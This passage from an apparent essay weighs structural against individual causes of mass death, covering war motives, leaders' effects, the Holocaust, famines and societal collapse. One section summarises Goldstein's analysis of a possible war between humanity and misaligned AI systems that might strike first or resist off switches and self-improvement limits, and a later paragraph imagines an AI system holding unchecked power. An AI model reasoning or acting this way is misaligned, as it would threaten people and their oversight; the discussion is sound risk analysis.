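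Lebow doubts that security is the main motive. He examined wars since 1648 that involved at least one great or rising power and killed more than 1,000 people, and identified 107 motives among the states that started them. Standing, meaning a state's rank among others, made up 58 percent, and security only 18 percent. He coded the motives himself while testing his own theory, though he says he favoured rival explanations in doubtful cases. He also finds that rising and dominant powers fought each other only twice, far fewer than the 12 wars Allison counts. Some of the gap comes from definitions, since Lebow classes Germany in 1914 as an established great power, neither rising nor declining.

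Even if Lebow is right, most of these wars came from competition, since states can gain rank only at one another's expense. But how much a government will sacrifice for rank depends on what its leaders and people admire. Lebow expects wars between great powers to become much rarer because victory no longer earns the respect it once did.

Lebow's evidence on the largest wars bears more directly on mass death, because the nine wars that drew in most of the great powers of their time caused about 90 percent of the casualties in great-power wars. In six of the nine, the state that began the war had expected a short fight with a weak opponent and was surprised when others joined in. Eight of the nine ended badly for whoever started them. Clauset and colleagues found that a few wars escalate far beyond the rest, and Lebow's cases suggest that the people who started those wars seldom intended them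 to escalate. This only partly favours a structural explanation, because Lebow also argues that the leaders often had good information about the danger and ignored it.

### When one side is an AI

Goldstein applies the bargaining model to a possible war between humanity and AI systems. He considers systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason strategically, and have roughly human-level power. He leaves out far stronger systems because they wouldn't bargain with us.

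Private information would be a severe problem in a war between people and AI systems. Test scores reveal little about how an AI system would do in a war, nobody has fought a war against one before, and the two sides might reason very differently from the same evidence. People might also refuse to believe that AI systems could bargain or win.

The commitment problem could be worse with AI. In the five-period example, humanity would be the declining state. AI systems tend to improve, sometimes suddenly, and might speed up their own improvement, so humans would have reason to doubt any deal that depended on the systems' restraint later. The systems, expecting a preventive attack, might strike first. Many of the obvious compromises would also shift power, either toward an AI system by letting it improve itself a little or away from it by adding an off switch.

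Goldstein also fears that a war would be hard to limit. Human enemies have often spared each other's cities or avoided poison gas because each side had something similar to lose. AI systems might have no cities or civilians of their own, and they might run in data centres inside human cities.

He calls this a misalignment risk, but he analyses it with a structural theory of war, and most of his remedies concern the relationship between humans and AI systems. They include measuring AI capabilities better, capping their growth, encouraging trade, and perhaps giving AI systems their own territory. Giving the systems goals compatible with ours would prevent such a war, but so would a reliable way to hold both sides to a bargain, even if the systems' goals stayed the same.

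## How much do individual leaders matter?

Rulers are interchangeable in the bargaining theory of war, because anyone governing the declining state in Fearon's model would have the same reason to attack. The dispute over whether real rulers are interchangeable is much older than the theory. The argument from history depends on the assumption that they mostly are, at least in the events that killed the most people.

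### Lightning, gunpowder and a French corporal

In *On Heroes, Hero-Worship, and the Heroic in History*, a series of lectures he began in May 1840, the historian Thomas Carlyle claimed that the history of the world is at bottom the history of its great men. Critics were already calling such men products of their time. Carlyle replied that societies in need of a great man had often gone to ruin because none came. He compared a troubled society to dry fuel and the great man to the lightning that ignites it. If he was right, nobody else does the same work when such a leader dies early, and events take a different course. Carlyle was thinking of saviours, but the same reasoning would apply to a leader who kills millions.

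The sociologist Herbert Spencer answered him in *The Study of Sociology*. Part of Spencer's case was a racist claim that some peoples could never produce a genius. His better argument was that a leader can do nothing without what society provides. Caesar needed disciplined Roman troops, and the Prussian general Moltke needed a nation of about forty million to supply his soldiers. Spencer thought crediting history to great men was like admiring a grain of detonating powder for sinking a ship while ignoring the main charge, the shell and the cannon. This implies that removing a leader would change some details, but the larger changes would come anyway because their main causes lie in earlier generations.

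Spencer's comparison shows less than he wanted, because the powder and the cannon are both needed to sink anything. Carlyle's fire likewise needs both lightning and fuel. Spencer also made an exception for early societies that did little except fight, where he agreed that a capable leader was all-important. He expected leaders to matter less as war stopped being the business of the whole male population, but forty years later governments were conscripting men by the million.

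In *War and Peace*, Leo Tolstoy asked why millions of men marched east in 1812 to kill people they had never met. He thought the causes historians gave, such as Napoleon's ambition or the wrongs done to the Duke of Oldenburg, were far too small to explain the event. He argued that Napoleon could not have invaded Russia if his soldiers had refused to go, so a corporal's willingness to serve a second term was as much a cause as Napoleon's refusal to withdraw beyond the Vistula. Tolstoy concluded that a king is "history's slave" and that great men are only labels for events.

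Tolstoy accepted that there would have been no war if Napoleon had not taken offence, but he denied that Napoleon could have acted differently. His comparison of Napoleon to a corporal fails because one corporal going home would have changed nothing. Tolstoy has to imagine a thousand others refusing as well, whereas Napoleon changing his mind would have been enough to prevent the war. Tolstoy was right, though, that Napoleon depended on his army's obedience, so Napoleon was not acting alone.

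### When leaders die by chance

*Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) tests part of this dispute, which Tolstoy thought nobody could settle. It compares countries' economies before and after a leader died in office from a cause such as a heart attack or a plane crash, because the timing of these deaths has little to do with the economy. Comparisons around other changes of leader are usually misleading, since voters and plotters often remove leaders when things are going badly. If the economy then recovers, the new leader may have had nothing to do with it.

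Jones and Olken found 57 national leaders who died in office between 1945 and 2000, from natural causes or in accidents, in countries with usable economic data. They compared average growth in the five years before each death with the five years after. Their model of a country's growth in one year is

g = ν + θl + ε

where ν is the country's usual growth rate, l is the quality of its leader, ε is chance, and θ measures how strongly the leader's quality affects growth. If leaders don't matter, θ is zero.

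A good leader's death should lower growth and a bad leader's should raise it, so the study tested for unusually large changes in either direction. Its statistic, J, is the observed variation divided by the variation that ordinary ups and downs would produce, so it should be about 1 if leaders don't matter.

| Leaders who died | Deaths | J | Chance of a J this high if leaders don't matter |
|---|---|---|---|
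| All | 57 | 1.31 | 6% |
| Autocrats | 29 | 1.62 | 2% |
| Democratic leaders | 22 | 1.00 | 46% |

In a second test, which makes fewer assumptions about how growth varies, the chance for all leaders is under 2 percent. When Jones and Olken pretended that the deaths had happened five or six years earlier, the effect disappeared, as it should if the deaths caused it.

J also gives the size of the effect. If successive leaders are unrelated in quality, J = 1 + 5θ²/σ², where θ is the standard deviation of leaders' effects on yearly growth and σ is the typical size of a country's yearly fluctuations, about 6 percentage points. Solving for θ gives 6 × √(0.312/5), so a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 points of growth a year. For autocrats the figure is 2.1 points.

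Leaders can matter on average even though nobody can say with confidence how much a particular one did. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) estimated individual leaders' contributions to economic growth and found that few were statistically distinguishable from zero. Growth did change sharply after some leaders died. Mozambique's economy shrank by an average of 7.7 percent a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4 percent a year after he died in a plane crash. China's growth averaged 1.7 percent under Mao and 5.9 percent afterwards.

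The effect among autocrats was strongest where they faced the least opposition. It was clear for nine who ruled without political parties and absent for fifteen whose countries had parties. The poorest countries showed no effect, perhaps because their governments were too weak to carry out a leader's wishes. These groups are small, but they suggest that leaders matter most when officials obey them and nobody is able to object.

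### Bullets that missed

For evidence closer to war than economic growth is, *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken 2007, final version 2009) uses 298 reported attempts to assassinate national leaders between 1875 and 2004. The attacker used the weapon in 251 of them, and 59 leaders died. Assassins often strike during a crisis, so comparing these countries with peaceful ones would be unfair. Jones and Olken instead compared the leaders who died with those who survived, reasoning that luck mostly decides whether a shot hits. In 1976, for example, a grenade bounced off the chest of Idi Amin, Uganda's dictator, and killed several bystanders.

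A country was 13 percentage points more likely to become a democracy after its autocrat was assassinated than after an assassination attempt failed. The difference was still visible ten years later. Killing a democratic leader had no such effect.

The results for war are weaker. Where a war with more than 1,000 battle deaths was already under way, killing the leader lowered the chance of it continuing by 25 percentage points. A gap that large would arise by chance between 8 and 13 percent of the time, depending on the test. In smaller conflicts since 1946, a leader's death seemed to make the fighting worse. A leader's death had no detectable effect on whether a new war began. The earlier study also found no unusual changes in conflict after natural deaths, but Jones and Olken warn that wars are too rare for their sample to rule out an effect.

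Neither study measures mass death. In the assassination data, a war that killed 1,001 soldiers counts the same as the Second World War, and a massacre or famine in peacetime doesn't count at all. Because a few events cause most of the deaths, we can learn little from an average over 59 assassinations about the rare ruler who might kill tens of millions. Both studies also compare a leader only with whoever came next, who may have been a loyal deputy with the same plans.

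Research on leaders' backgrounds addresses war more directly. Michael Horowitz and Allan Stam found that leaders who had served in the military without seeing combat were especially likely to start wars and armed disputes. This suggests that it matters who leads a country, but it is weaker evidence than a leader's chance death, because a country already heading for war may prefer a leader who has served in the military.

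### Was Hitler necessary?

On 8 November 1939, bad weather stopped Hitler from flying back to Berlin, so he left a Munich beer hall early to catch a train. If he had stayed another 13 minutes, a bomb would probably have killed him. The war in Europe was two months old, and nearly all of its deaths were still to come.

The political scientist John Mueller, in an essay for War on the Rocks, argues that without Hitler there would have been no Second World War in Europe. After 1918, he writes, almost everyone in Europe thought that deliberately starting a war was unjustifiable. He argues that another continental war could happen only if Germany wanted land that other major countries would fight to protect, and was willing and able to fight them for it. In his view, only Hitler had both the desire and the will. Mueller quotes the military historian John Keegan, who wrote that "only one European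 really wanted war", and another historian who noted that military advisers in every country expected defeat. He also cites Robert Jervis, who set out the security dilemma and could be expected to favour a structural explanation. Jervis wrote that few scholars believe the European war would have occurred if Hitler had not been bent on conquest.

Keegan's phrase is an overstatement, since Stalin attacked Finland in 1939 and Mussolini had already invaded Ethiopia and Albania. But those were wars against much weaker countries, so they don't refute Mueller's claim about a general war.

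A. J. P. Taylor gave the best-known structural answer in *The Origins of the Second World War* (1961). He portrayed Hitler as pursuing much the same foreign policy as earlier German statesmen and taking advantage of other governments' mistakes. Most German politicians of the 1920s did want to revise the borders drawn after the First World War, but Taylor's argument is much weaker on whether they would have been willing to fight Britain, France and the Soviet Union to do so.

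*A Questionable Counterfactual* (2014) discusses an interview in which the German historian Horst Möller also points to causes of the war other than Hitler. He blames the Treaty of Versailles for creating problems with national minorities, such as the three million Germans on the Czechoslovak side of the border, and thinks a more reasonable settlement might have prevented the war. He adds that the Allies could have avoided it by responding differently to Hitler. Both claims are compatible with Mueller's, and the second assumes Hitler's aggression.

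The historian Ian Kershaw stresses how many governments were involved. According to *The Deciders*, a review of his book in The New Republic, several separate conflicts merged into a world war because of decisions made in London, Berlin, Tokyo, Rome, Moscow and Washington between May 1940 and the autumn of 1941. This means that more leaders mattered, though others in their positions might not have made the same choices. Moving all 70 million deaths in Steinhardt's table into the agential column therefore overstates Hitler's part, since they include deaths from the war in Asia, where Japan had invaded China in 1937.

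The structural explanation of the Holocaust concerns the German state. Hans Mommsen called Hitler a "weak dictator" and argued that rival Nazi agencies drove one another to ever more extreme measures. Officials could indeed advance by being more radical than their competitors, but they were competing to carry out what they took to be Hitler's wishes. Under a leader with different wishes, their ambition might have gone into something else.

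The National Interest's *Kill the Fuhrer* (2021) suggests that without Hitler the Holocaust might never have happened, though antisemitism would have persisted. That surely depends on when he is removed from history. If he had died in 1919, it is hard to see who else would have combined his hatred of Jews with his political success. By 1942 the killing had its own organisation, with committed men such as Heinrich Himmler in charge, and it might well have continued without Hitler.

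On balance Mueller seems right about the war in Europe. Many Germans resented the peace of 1919, but there is little sign that another plausible German leader would have gambled on conquering the continent. So the claim that most of these deaths would have happened under any leader fails for the deadliest war on record.

### Stalin, Mao and the fear of coups

In 2020 David Althaus and Tobias Baumann published an essay on what they call malevolent actors, people who score high on narcissism, psychopathy, sadism and Machiavellianism (a cold willingness to manipulate others). They think Hitler, Stalin and Mao probably fitted this description, and that such people are drawn to power and good at getting it. In a discussion of the essay, one of them added that Stalin and Mao rose partly by seeming more modest and less ruthless than they were. Many of Stalin's rivals didn't see the danger at first.

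One reader objected that much of what looks like cruelty may be a sensible response to the threat of a coup. Many dictators purge or rotate their officers and divide their armed forces so that no single group can overthrow them. Suppose a country's first dictator refuses to kill disloyal generals and they kill him, and the second makes the same mistake. By the fourth or fifth, whoever holds power will either be ruthless by nature or have learned to act that way. The killing would then result from the position, and an outsider who blamed it on personality would be wrong.

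This is a good objection to diagnosing a dictator from his purges. It also points to a risk of circular reasoning, because if the killings are the main reason for calling Stalin malevolent, his malevolence can't also explain them. Independent evidence would have to come from how he behaved before he had power, or when killing gained him nothing.

But the objection explains only some of the deaths. Most of the roughly 700,000 people whom Stalin's police shot in 1937 and 1938 were ordinary citizens, who couldn't have led a coup as a general could. The reader who raised the objection also acknowledged that many rulers step down when they lose support and are mostly forgotten. Another commenter pointed out that people who dislike the idea of killing rivals may never try to become dictators. If so, the position rewards ruthlessness partly by attracting and keeping ruthless people, and their character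 remains part of the cause.

Stalin's death from a stroke in 1953 provides a rough test. His successors inherited the same party, secret police and labour camps, but killed far fewer people. They soon overthrew Lavrenty Beria, who ran the secret police, and mass killing did not resume under Nikita Khrushchev. The change of leader may not explain all of the difference, because the Soviet state was more secure in 1953 than in 1937, and its leading officials had all learned what another purge could do to them.

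The Cultural Revolution ended after Mao died in 1976, and Deng Xiaoping began market reforms within a few years. Mao had started the Cultural Revolution partly to defeat rivals in his own party, so his need to keep power helps explain it, but not why he chose a campaign that set students against their teachers across the country. It is harder to judge how much Mao himself mattered in the Great Leap Forward famine, because officials had their own reasons to hide it from him.

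### Who gives a leader power?

A middle view fits this evidence better than Carlyle's or Tolstoy's. Social structures determine how much power a leader has, and the leader chooses how to use it. Jones and Olken trace this idea to the sociologist Max Weber. In their equation, a leader's effect on the country depends on the product of θ, the power that institutions allow the leader, and l, the leader's own contribution. A cruel president whom courts and voters can stop may do little harm, while an equally cruel dictator may kill millions.

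Hitler shows how large the first term can be. Knox (2021), in *Germany, Adolf Hitler, and the second World War*, describes an apparently insignificant Austrian immigrant, with no inherited connections to the German elite, who gained absolute power over the world's second-largest industrial economy and an army that at first far surpassed its enemies in skill. Hitler did not create that economy, and in a small, poor country the same man could not have started a world war. Knox also quotes Hitler telling his commanders, ten days before the invasion of Poland, that Genghis Khan had driven millions of women and children to their deaths and that history remembered him only as the founder of a great state.

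The middle view is still too simple, because leaders change the institutions that are supposed to limit them. Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 under a constitution with a parliament and rival parties, and within six months he had banned every party but his own. The assassination study is further evidence of this, since killing an autocrat made democracy more likely. Structures also affect who gains power, as well as how much they can do with it. A depression or a lost war can make voters more willing to accept an extremist they would otherwise have ignored.

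People who worry about AI draw on both sides of this dispute. If leaders are interchangeable, putting a more cautious person in charge of an AI company achieves little, because competitors will push the newcomer into the same risks. Those who share Krueger's view therefore tend to favor changing the incentives through rules that bind every company. If leaders are not interchangeable, the values of whoever controls the most capable systems matter a great deal. Althaus and Baumann worry about a malevolent person with access to advanced AI. Misalignment researchers have a similar worry about the AI system itself, which might one day hold the power instead.

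On the middle view, the importance of individual leaders could change over time. While several companies are close rivals, each chief executive is like a leader constrained by other parties, and incentives may explain most of what they do. If one company or AI system pulled far ahead, it would be more like an autocrat with no opposition, and its aims would matter much more. So even if competition drives today's decisions about AI, it might not be the main cause of a catastrophe that happened after one company or system had won.

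## Why do people starve in famines?

Eight of the 17 events on Steinhardt's strict list are famines. If famines came simply from bad harvests, they would belong with epidemics, as disasters with neither a structural nor an agential cause. They would then be no better evidence for the structural argument than wars are, even though no one decides to cause a drought. The economist Amartya Sen made the best-known case against blaming harvests alone in *Poverty and Famines* (1981), where he argued that people often starve because they lose the ability to get food, even when there is enough of it nearby.

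### Entitlement

Sen begins with what a person owns, which he calls an endowment. A farmer may own land and an ox, while a labourer may own little except the ability to work. People use their endowments to grow food, or sell labour or goods to buy it, and some also receive food from the state. A person's entitlement is all the food they can legally obtain in these ways, and they starve when it is less than they need. This can happen because they lose part of their endowment, as when a flood washes away a field, or because they can no longer exchange what they own for enough food, even though they have lost none of it.

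A labourer who earns 10 coins a day where rice costs 5 coins a kilogram can buy 2 kilograms with a day's wage, or half a kilogram each for a family of four. If the wage rises to 13 coins and the price of rice to 20, while the harvest stays the same, a day's wage buys only 0.65 kilograms. Each member of the family then gets fewer than 600 calories a day, and the family starves despite the higher wage.

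Prices can rise this much even if the supply of rice doesn't fall, as long as other people have more money to spend. Suppose a market sells 200 kilograms of rice a day. Fifty labourers spend all their wages there, 500 coins a day, and other buyers spend another 500, so rice costs 1,000/200 = 5 coins per kilogram. Then a war begins, and army contracts raise the other buyers' spending to 3,350 coins, while the labourers' spending rises only to 650. The price becomes 4,000/200 = 20 coins, and the labourers can buy only 32.5 kilograms a day, down from 100. Nobody in this market wants the labourers to starve, so the cause is structural.

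The theory also predicts who will go hungry. A sharecropper who keeps part of the crop still has rice when the price quadruples, but a barber or a fisherman has to buy it. Sen acknowledged that the theory is less useful when someone takes food by force, because entitlements cover only legal ways of getting it. A farmer can go hungry because soldiers seized his grain, even if its market price hasn't changed.

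### Bengal in 1943

Sen's main example was the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed around 3 million people in British India. By his estimate, the food supply that year was only about 5 percent below the average of the previous five years, and 13 percent above that of 1941, when there was no famine. But military spending had pushed up prices. In Calcutta, the wholesale price of rice more than doubled between December 1942 and May 1943, while farm labourers' wages lagged far behind. Labourers and fishermen were much more likely to become destitute than peasants who grew their own rice. Many of Calcutta's industrial and government workers could buy subsidised food.

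Critics think Sen understated the shortage. His supply figures relied on official crop forecasts, which were very unreliable. The historian Mark Tauger pointed to records from rice research stations, where yields had fallen in 1942 by far more than the forecasts implied, and blamed a fungal disease. The economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda also concludes that there was a real food shortage, and that the authorities played it down because they put the war first.

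If the critics are right, Bengal is a poor example of famine without a shortage. Sen's theory would still help explain who died, because a bad harvest also raises prices and labourers were least able to pay them. But a shortage in one province doesn't explain why so little grain came from elsewhere. Britain's war cabinet repeatedly refused to provide enough ships. Officials had also removed rice and boats from coastal areas to keep them from a Japanese invasion force.

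Archibald Wavell, who became viceroy in October 1943, soon had the army move food into the countryside. A good winter harvest also helped bring prices down, so Wavell doesn't deserve all the credit, but his predecessor could have used the army months earlier. Even in the standard example of a famine caused by markets, different leaders might have saved many lives.

### Grain quotas in the Great Leap Forward

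China's famine of 1958–1962 began with Mao's programme to industrialise the country at great speed. His government moved peasants into communes and put many of them to work making steel. The World Peace Foundation's *Mao's Great Leap Forward Famine in Perspective* describes how local officials, out of fear and ambition, competed to report wildly exaggerated harvests. The state then based its share of the grain on those reports.

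In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine* (2015), the economists Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared show that rural death rates during the famine were higher in regions that produced more food per person, which was not true in other years. They estimate that the countryside as a whole kept enough grain to have avoided a severe famine if everyone had received a similar share.

Their explanation is that the state set quotas in advance, based on each region's expected harvest, and took a larger share from more productive regions. It could not adjust the quotas quickly when harvests fell. Suppose two regions have equal populations, the state takes everything it expects them to grow above 210 kilograms per person, and harvests then come in 15 percent below expectations.

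| Kilograms per person | Productive region | Poor region |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 400 | 220 |
| Quota | 190 | 10 |
| Actual harvest | 340 | 187 |
| Left to eat | 150 | 177 |

If a person needs 160 kilograms of grain to survive, people starve in the productive region and live in the poor one, although the average across both is 163.5. The state could have collected just as much grain and left everyone at least 160 kilograms by taking 180 from the productive region and 20 from the poor one. Meng and her co-authors estimate that the inflexible quotas account for roughly a third to two-fifths of the deaths.

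Officials' career incentives also mattered. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (James Kung and Shuo Chen, 2011) compares provinces run by full members of the party's Central Committee with provinces run by alternate members, who had more to gain from a promotion. The alternates took more grain, and Kung and Chen attribute about 17 percent of the excess death rate to this difference in rank.

Rigid quotas and career incentives are structural causes, but they operated inside a programme that Mao had chosen, and he had a chance to stop it. By the spring of 1959 there were reports of more than 25 million people without food. That summer the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Leap at a party meeting. Mao dismissed him and began a campaign against others who shared Peng's doubts, and the leadership did not start to reverse the policy until 1961. Most of the victims would probably have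 survived if Mao had listened to Peng.

### Ukraine in 1932–33

The Soviet famine of the early 1930s also followed the collectivisation of farms and heavy grain requisitions. The World Peace Foundation's *Historic Famines*, a table of deaths and causes, puts the toll at 3 million in Ukraine and 1.5 million each in Kazakhstan and southern Russia. Historians have long disagreed about whether Stalin singled out Ukrainians or imposed harsh requisitions on every grain-growing region.

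In *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932–33* (2021), Andrei Markevich, Natalya Naumenko and Nancy Qian found that Ukraine had produced enough food in 1932 to avoid a famine. Across the Soviet regions they studied, death rates in 1933 were higher where ethnic Ukrainians made up more of the population, even outside Ukraine, and were unrelated to farmland productivity. The state also planned to take more grain, and leave less, where more Ukrainians lived. If the quotas had merely been rigid, as in China, death rates should have been higher where the farmland was more productive.

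By their estimate, bias against Ukrainians explains up to 92 percent of famine deaths in Ukraine. The estimate relies on a statistical comparison with places where few Ukrainians lived, and Ukrainian villages might have differed from Russian ones in other ways, such as how strongly they resisted collectivisation. In an earlier paper, *The Political Economy of Famine* (2021), Naumenko estimated that weather explained at most 8 percent of excess deaths in Ukraine and collectivisation up to 52 percent, and found only some evidence of ethnic discrimination. The two results are partly compatible, since the state could have imposed collectivisation more harshly on Ukrainians.

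Kazakhs lost a larger share of their population than Ukrainians did, so hostility to Ukrainians can't explain the whole Soviet famine. Still, the evidence of bias in the grain plans makes it hard to treat the deaths in Ukraine as only a side effect of bad economics. Alex de Waal (2017), in *The end of famine?*, judges that the famine began with collectivisation, but that Stalin intensified it and aimed it at Ukraine once he saw its effects. So Stalin may have intended the famine in 1933 but not in 1931.

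### A catalogue of 150 years

De Waal leads research on mass starvation at the World Peace Foundation at Tufts University. The foundation's catalogue, updated in May 2025, covers famines since 1870 that killed at least 100,000 people. It counts deaths from disease and exposure in a starving population but leaves out deaths from direct violence. The foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality* puts the total at about 140 million deaths, of which fewer than 9 million came after 1970.

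De Waal, Hatton and Krifcher (2025) report in *Famine Datasets Methodological Annex* that most of these famines were associated with war, and that drought rarely caused one without help from war or government policy. They warn that old death tolls come from inconsistent methods and support only general conclusions. In *Natural Disasters and Man-made Famines*, de Waal sorts 68 famines by their immediate trigger. War triggered 36, a natural calamity 16, government policy 11 and genocide 5. All 16 famines with natural triggers struck countries with annual output per person below $1,100 at 2011 prices, and the last drought-triggered ones were in the 1980s.

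Human causes can contribute to a famine even when a natural event triggers it. The El Niño drought of 1876–77, which struck India, also set off famines that killed 9.5 million people in China and 500,000 in Brazil, according to the foundation's 2026 article on *Historic Famines*. China was still recovering from the Taiping Rebellion when the drought struck.

Relief policy mattered too. When drought struck Bihar in 1873–74, Richard Temple, who ran the relief effort, imported nearly half a million tons of rice, and his superiors criticised the expense. In southern India in 1877, Temple cut the ration for men on relief works to about a pound of grain a day plus a small coin. The later drought was far larger, so the cuts explain only some of the difference in deaths between the two famines. Because Temple ran both relief efforts, replacing him might have changed little unless the government also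 changed its mind about spending.

De Waal borrows the historian Richard Tawney's comparison of the peasant to a man standing up to his neck in water, so that even a ripple might drown him. The water level represents lasting causes such as poverty, and the ripple is the trigger. Over the past seventy years the water has fallen a long way in most countries, so it now takes a much bigger wave to drown anyone. De Waal concludes that political decisions and military tactics have become more important causes of the famines that still happen.

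War alone is usually not enough to cause a famine either. The World Peace Foundation's *War Famines* finds that since 1950 about one war in ten has led to a famine with at least 100,000 deaths. The Korean and Vietnam wars killed enormous numbers of people in battle, but the foundation records no mass starvation in either. Poverty may explain some of the difference between wars, and so may decisions to besiege towns, burn crops or block relief.

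We can't tell from the catalogue what share of famine deaths had mainly structural causes. It lists structural causes for its famines, but it uses the term for enduring conditions that leave people vulnerable, and it doesn't estimate how many people would have died without them. The World Peace Foundation's *Historic Drivers and Triggers of Famine* counts how often scholars mention each kind of cause across 83 famines. Conflict, policy, climate and disease each come up at least 30 times, so the same famine often appears under several causes.

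### Do democracies avoid famine?

Sen also claimed that no famine has ever taken place in a functioning democracy. Governments that face elections and a free press have a strong reason to act before voters starve, and newspapers report where people are going hungry. The officials who hid the shortages of the Great Leap faced neither elections nor a free press. Britain was a democracy during the Bengal famine of 1943, but Bengalis could not vote out its war cabinet.

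De Waal checked the claim against a score for freedom of expression in the World Peace Foundation's *Famine in the Dark*. Very few famines struck countries that scored above the average for their region, and most of the exceptions were in collapsed states or among persecuted minorities. Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005 had famines despite relatively free expression, but these killed about 3,000 and 40,000 people, well below the catalogue's threshold. India had a famine in Bihar in 1966–67, when the government did little about a well-publicised problem. Scholars have suggested that the people affected were too few and had too little political influence to make it act.

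Southern Sudan in 1988 is the most serious counterexample to Sen's claim, since about 250,000 people died while the country had an elected parliament. Civil war had kept much of the south from voting, so Sen's defenders can say that this democracy wasn't functioning. But if any democracy that lets people starve doesn't count as functioning, the claim is true by definition.

Free countries also tend to be richer, and wealth protects people from famine under any government. India is a better test because it was still very poor after independence in 1947. It had no more famines on the scale of Bengal's, but democracy can't explain all the improvement. The foundation's table lists no Indian famine between 1907 and 1942, when Britain still ruled, and it describes the colonial relief rules as more effective by 1906.

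Sen's claim holds up fairly well for very large famines but badly for smaller ones. Elections seem to help only when hungry people have political allies. De Waal (2000), in *Democratic Political Process and the Fight Against Famine*, argues that an "anti-famine political contract" depends on which coalitions form. This explanation is structural, but it works through rulers' choices, because elections give a ruler who would otherwise ignore a famine a reason to stop it.

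### Four degrees of famine crime

In *Famine Crimes in International Law* (2003), the legal scholar David Marcus graded those choices by how far the authorities were to blame for the famine, and argued that the two worst degrees should be crimes under international law. The cases in the table seem to fit each description.

| Degree | What the authorities do | A case that fits |
|---|---|---|
| First | Use hunger deliberately to exterminate people | Germany's Hunger Plan, 1941–44 |
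| Second | Cause a famine through their policies, and carry on once they know | The Great Leap Forward |
| Third | Have the means to help but ignore the hunger | Southern India, 1876–78 |
| Fourth | Lack the ability to respond to a drought or price shock | The West African Sahel, 1913–14 |

De Waal and his colleagues keep Marcus's degrees in the catalogue but call the classification subjective and its boundaries controversial. WGBH's *What Today's Headlines About Famine Get Wrong* (2018) reports that de Waal, using an older version of the data, found that 70 percent of deaths occurred in famines that governments created through intent or reckless incompetence. Those famines correspond roughly to the first two degrees, and the other 30 percent of deaths to indifference and incapacity.

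A later count of famine deaths by ruler allows a rough split of the 70 percent. The World Peace Foundation's *Who is the World's Greatest Famine Criminal?* attributes 53 million deaths, almost 40 percent of famine deaths since 1870, to famines deliberately made by Mao, Hitler, Stalin, Leopold II of Belgium and Cambodia's Pol Pot. Mao accounts for 36 million of these, though the foundation accepts that he did not organise the Great Leap to kill people on such a scale. The other four account for about 17 million, or 12 percent of the 140 million famine deaths. Not all of those were exterminations, since Leopold wanted forced labour. So deliberate extermination probably caused around a tenth of famine deaths, and recklessness more than half.

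Extermination is rarer still by number of events, as genocide triggered 5 of the 68 famines. Recklessness is harder to count because many of the 36 famines triggered by war could fall into any of the four degrees. War was a cause of Yemen's 2016–21 famine, but Africa at LSE's *Inflicted Starvation* (2018) cites it as an example of the second degree because of the Saudi and Emirati blockade.

The count by rulers also changes when the foundation ranks regimes instead of individuals. Ten regimes then account for 65 percent of all famine deaths, and the British Empire rises to third place. No single viceroy or prime minister was responsible for all of the empire's famines, which is a reason to see them as more structural than Mao's.

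### Sudan and Gaza

Two famines in 2025 show how closely war and intent can be connected. Under the UN-backed Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), an area is generally in famine when at least a fifth of households face an extreme lack of food, child malnutrition passes a set level, and at least two people in every 10,000 die each day. In *WFP Global Outlook*, Khorsandi quotes a World Food Programme official who said that 2025 was the first year this century with two confirmed famines. Balmer (2026) reports in *War, drought, aid shortfall to fuel hunger in 2026, global report says* that the 2026 edition of an annual report on food crises also recorded two famines, for the first time in its ten-year history.

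Sudan's army and a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces, have been at war since April 2023. The IPC found famine in the Zamzam displacement camp in 2024 and in the cities of El Fasher and Kadugli in November 2025. The Rapid Support Forces had besieged El Fasher for about eighteen months before capturing it, and the army had also obstructed aid. The war's damage to farms, markets and public services would have caused some hunger without any siege, but people in El Fasher starved under a blockade that commanders could have lifted.

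The IPC confirmed a famine in and around Gaza City on 22 August 2025. Israel had blocked all food from entering Gaza from early March until the second half of May, and allowed in limited amounts afterwards. Its government rejected the finding, denied having a policy of starvation, and blamed Hamas and the UN's distribution of aid. The International Criminal Court had issued an arrest warrant for Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu in November 2024, on charges that included starvation as a method of warfare.

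More food entered Gaza after the ceasefire of October 2025, and by December the IPC found no part of the territory still in famine, though hunger remained severe. Gaza's poverty and ruined farmland were much the same in December as in August, but people had more access to food, so comparing the two months is close to a test of removing one cause. The comparison shows that restricted access was necessary for the famine, whether or not Israeli leaders intended people to starve.

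### When institutions work as designed

The common description of famine as institutional failure, which implies that nobody chose it, fits some famines better than others. It fits the Sahel in 1913–14, where the colonial state could not provide relief. It fits Ukraine in 1933 much less well, because Soviet officials who collected the grain and police who stopped hungry peasants from leaving were doing what the leadership wanted. The Great Leap famine lies between the two, because China's quota system failed to detect falling harvests but was very effective at taking grain away.

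The older famines give the argument from history more support. All eight famines on Steinhardt's strict list began before 1912. None was a known campaign of extermination, and poverty, weak states and colonial rule are plausible main causes of most of them. Steinhardt's figure of 22 million deaths in the Chinese famine of 1907–1911 is doubtful, and the World Peace Foundation's 2024 table lists no Chinese famine between 1901 and 1920.

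The Great Leap famine would join the list if we used the foundation's toll of 36 million, about 1.2 percent of humanity. Counting it as mainly agential would reduce the structural share of famine deaths on the list from 100 percent to 72 percent (92/128). Also excluding the 22 million deaths for 1907–1911 would reduce the share to 66 percent (70/106). Even that figure depends on the assumption that a different ruler could not have prevented most of the deaths in any of the older famines.

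## What does the collapse of past societies show?

Steinhardt's lists have no category for societal collapse. But scholars usually attribute collapse to slow changes in institutions rather than to any ruler's plan, so it is an obvious parallel for an AI catastrophe that nobody intended.

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter defined collapse as a "rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity", a definition quoted in *The risk of climate ruin*. By complexity he meant things like specialised jobs, layers of officials and central control, so a society can collapse in his sense without anyone dying early. Jared Diamond's definition allows for a drastic fall in population as well as a loss of complexity. *Barbarigenesis and the collapse of complex societies* treats a shrinking population as a feature of severe cases only.

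### When complexity stops paying

In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), Tainter argued that societies solve problems by adding officials, rules and specialists, all of which take food, money or labour to support. The first additions bring large benefits, but later ones bring less and less. Eventually the society is supporting a large administration and has little to spare, so it collapses under an invasion or drought that it could once have survived.

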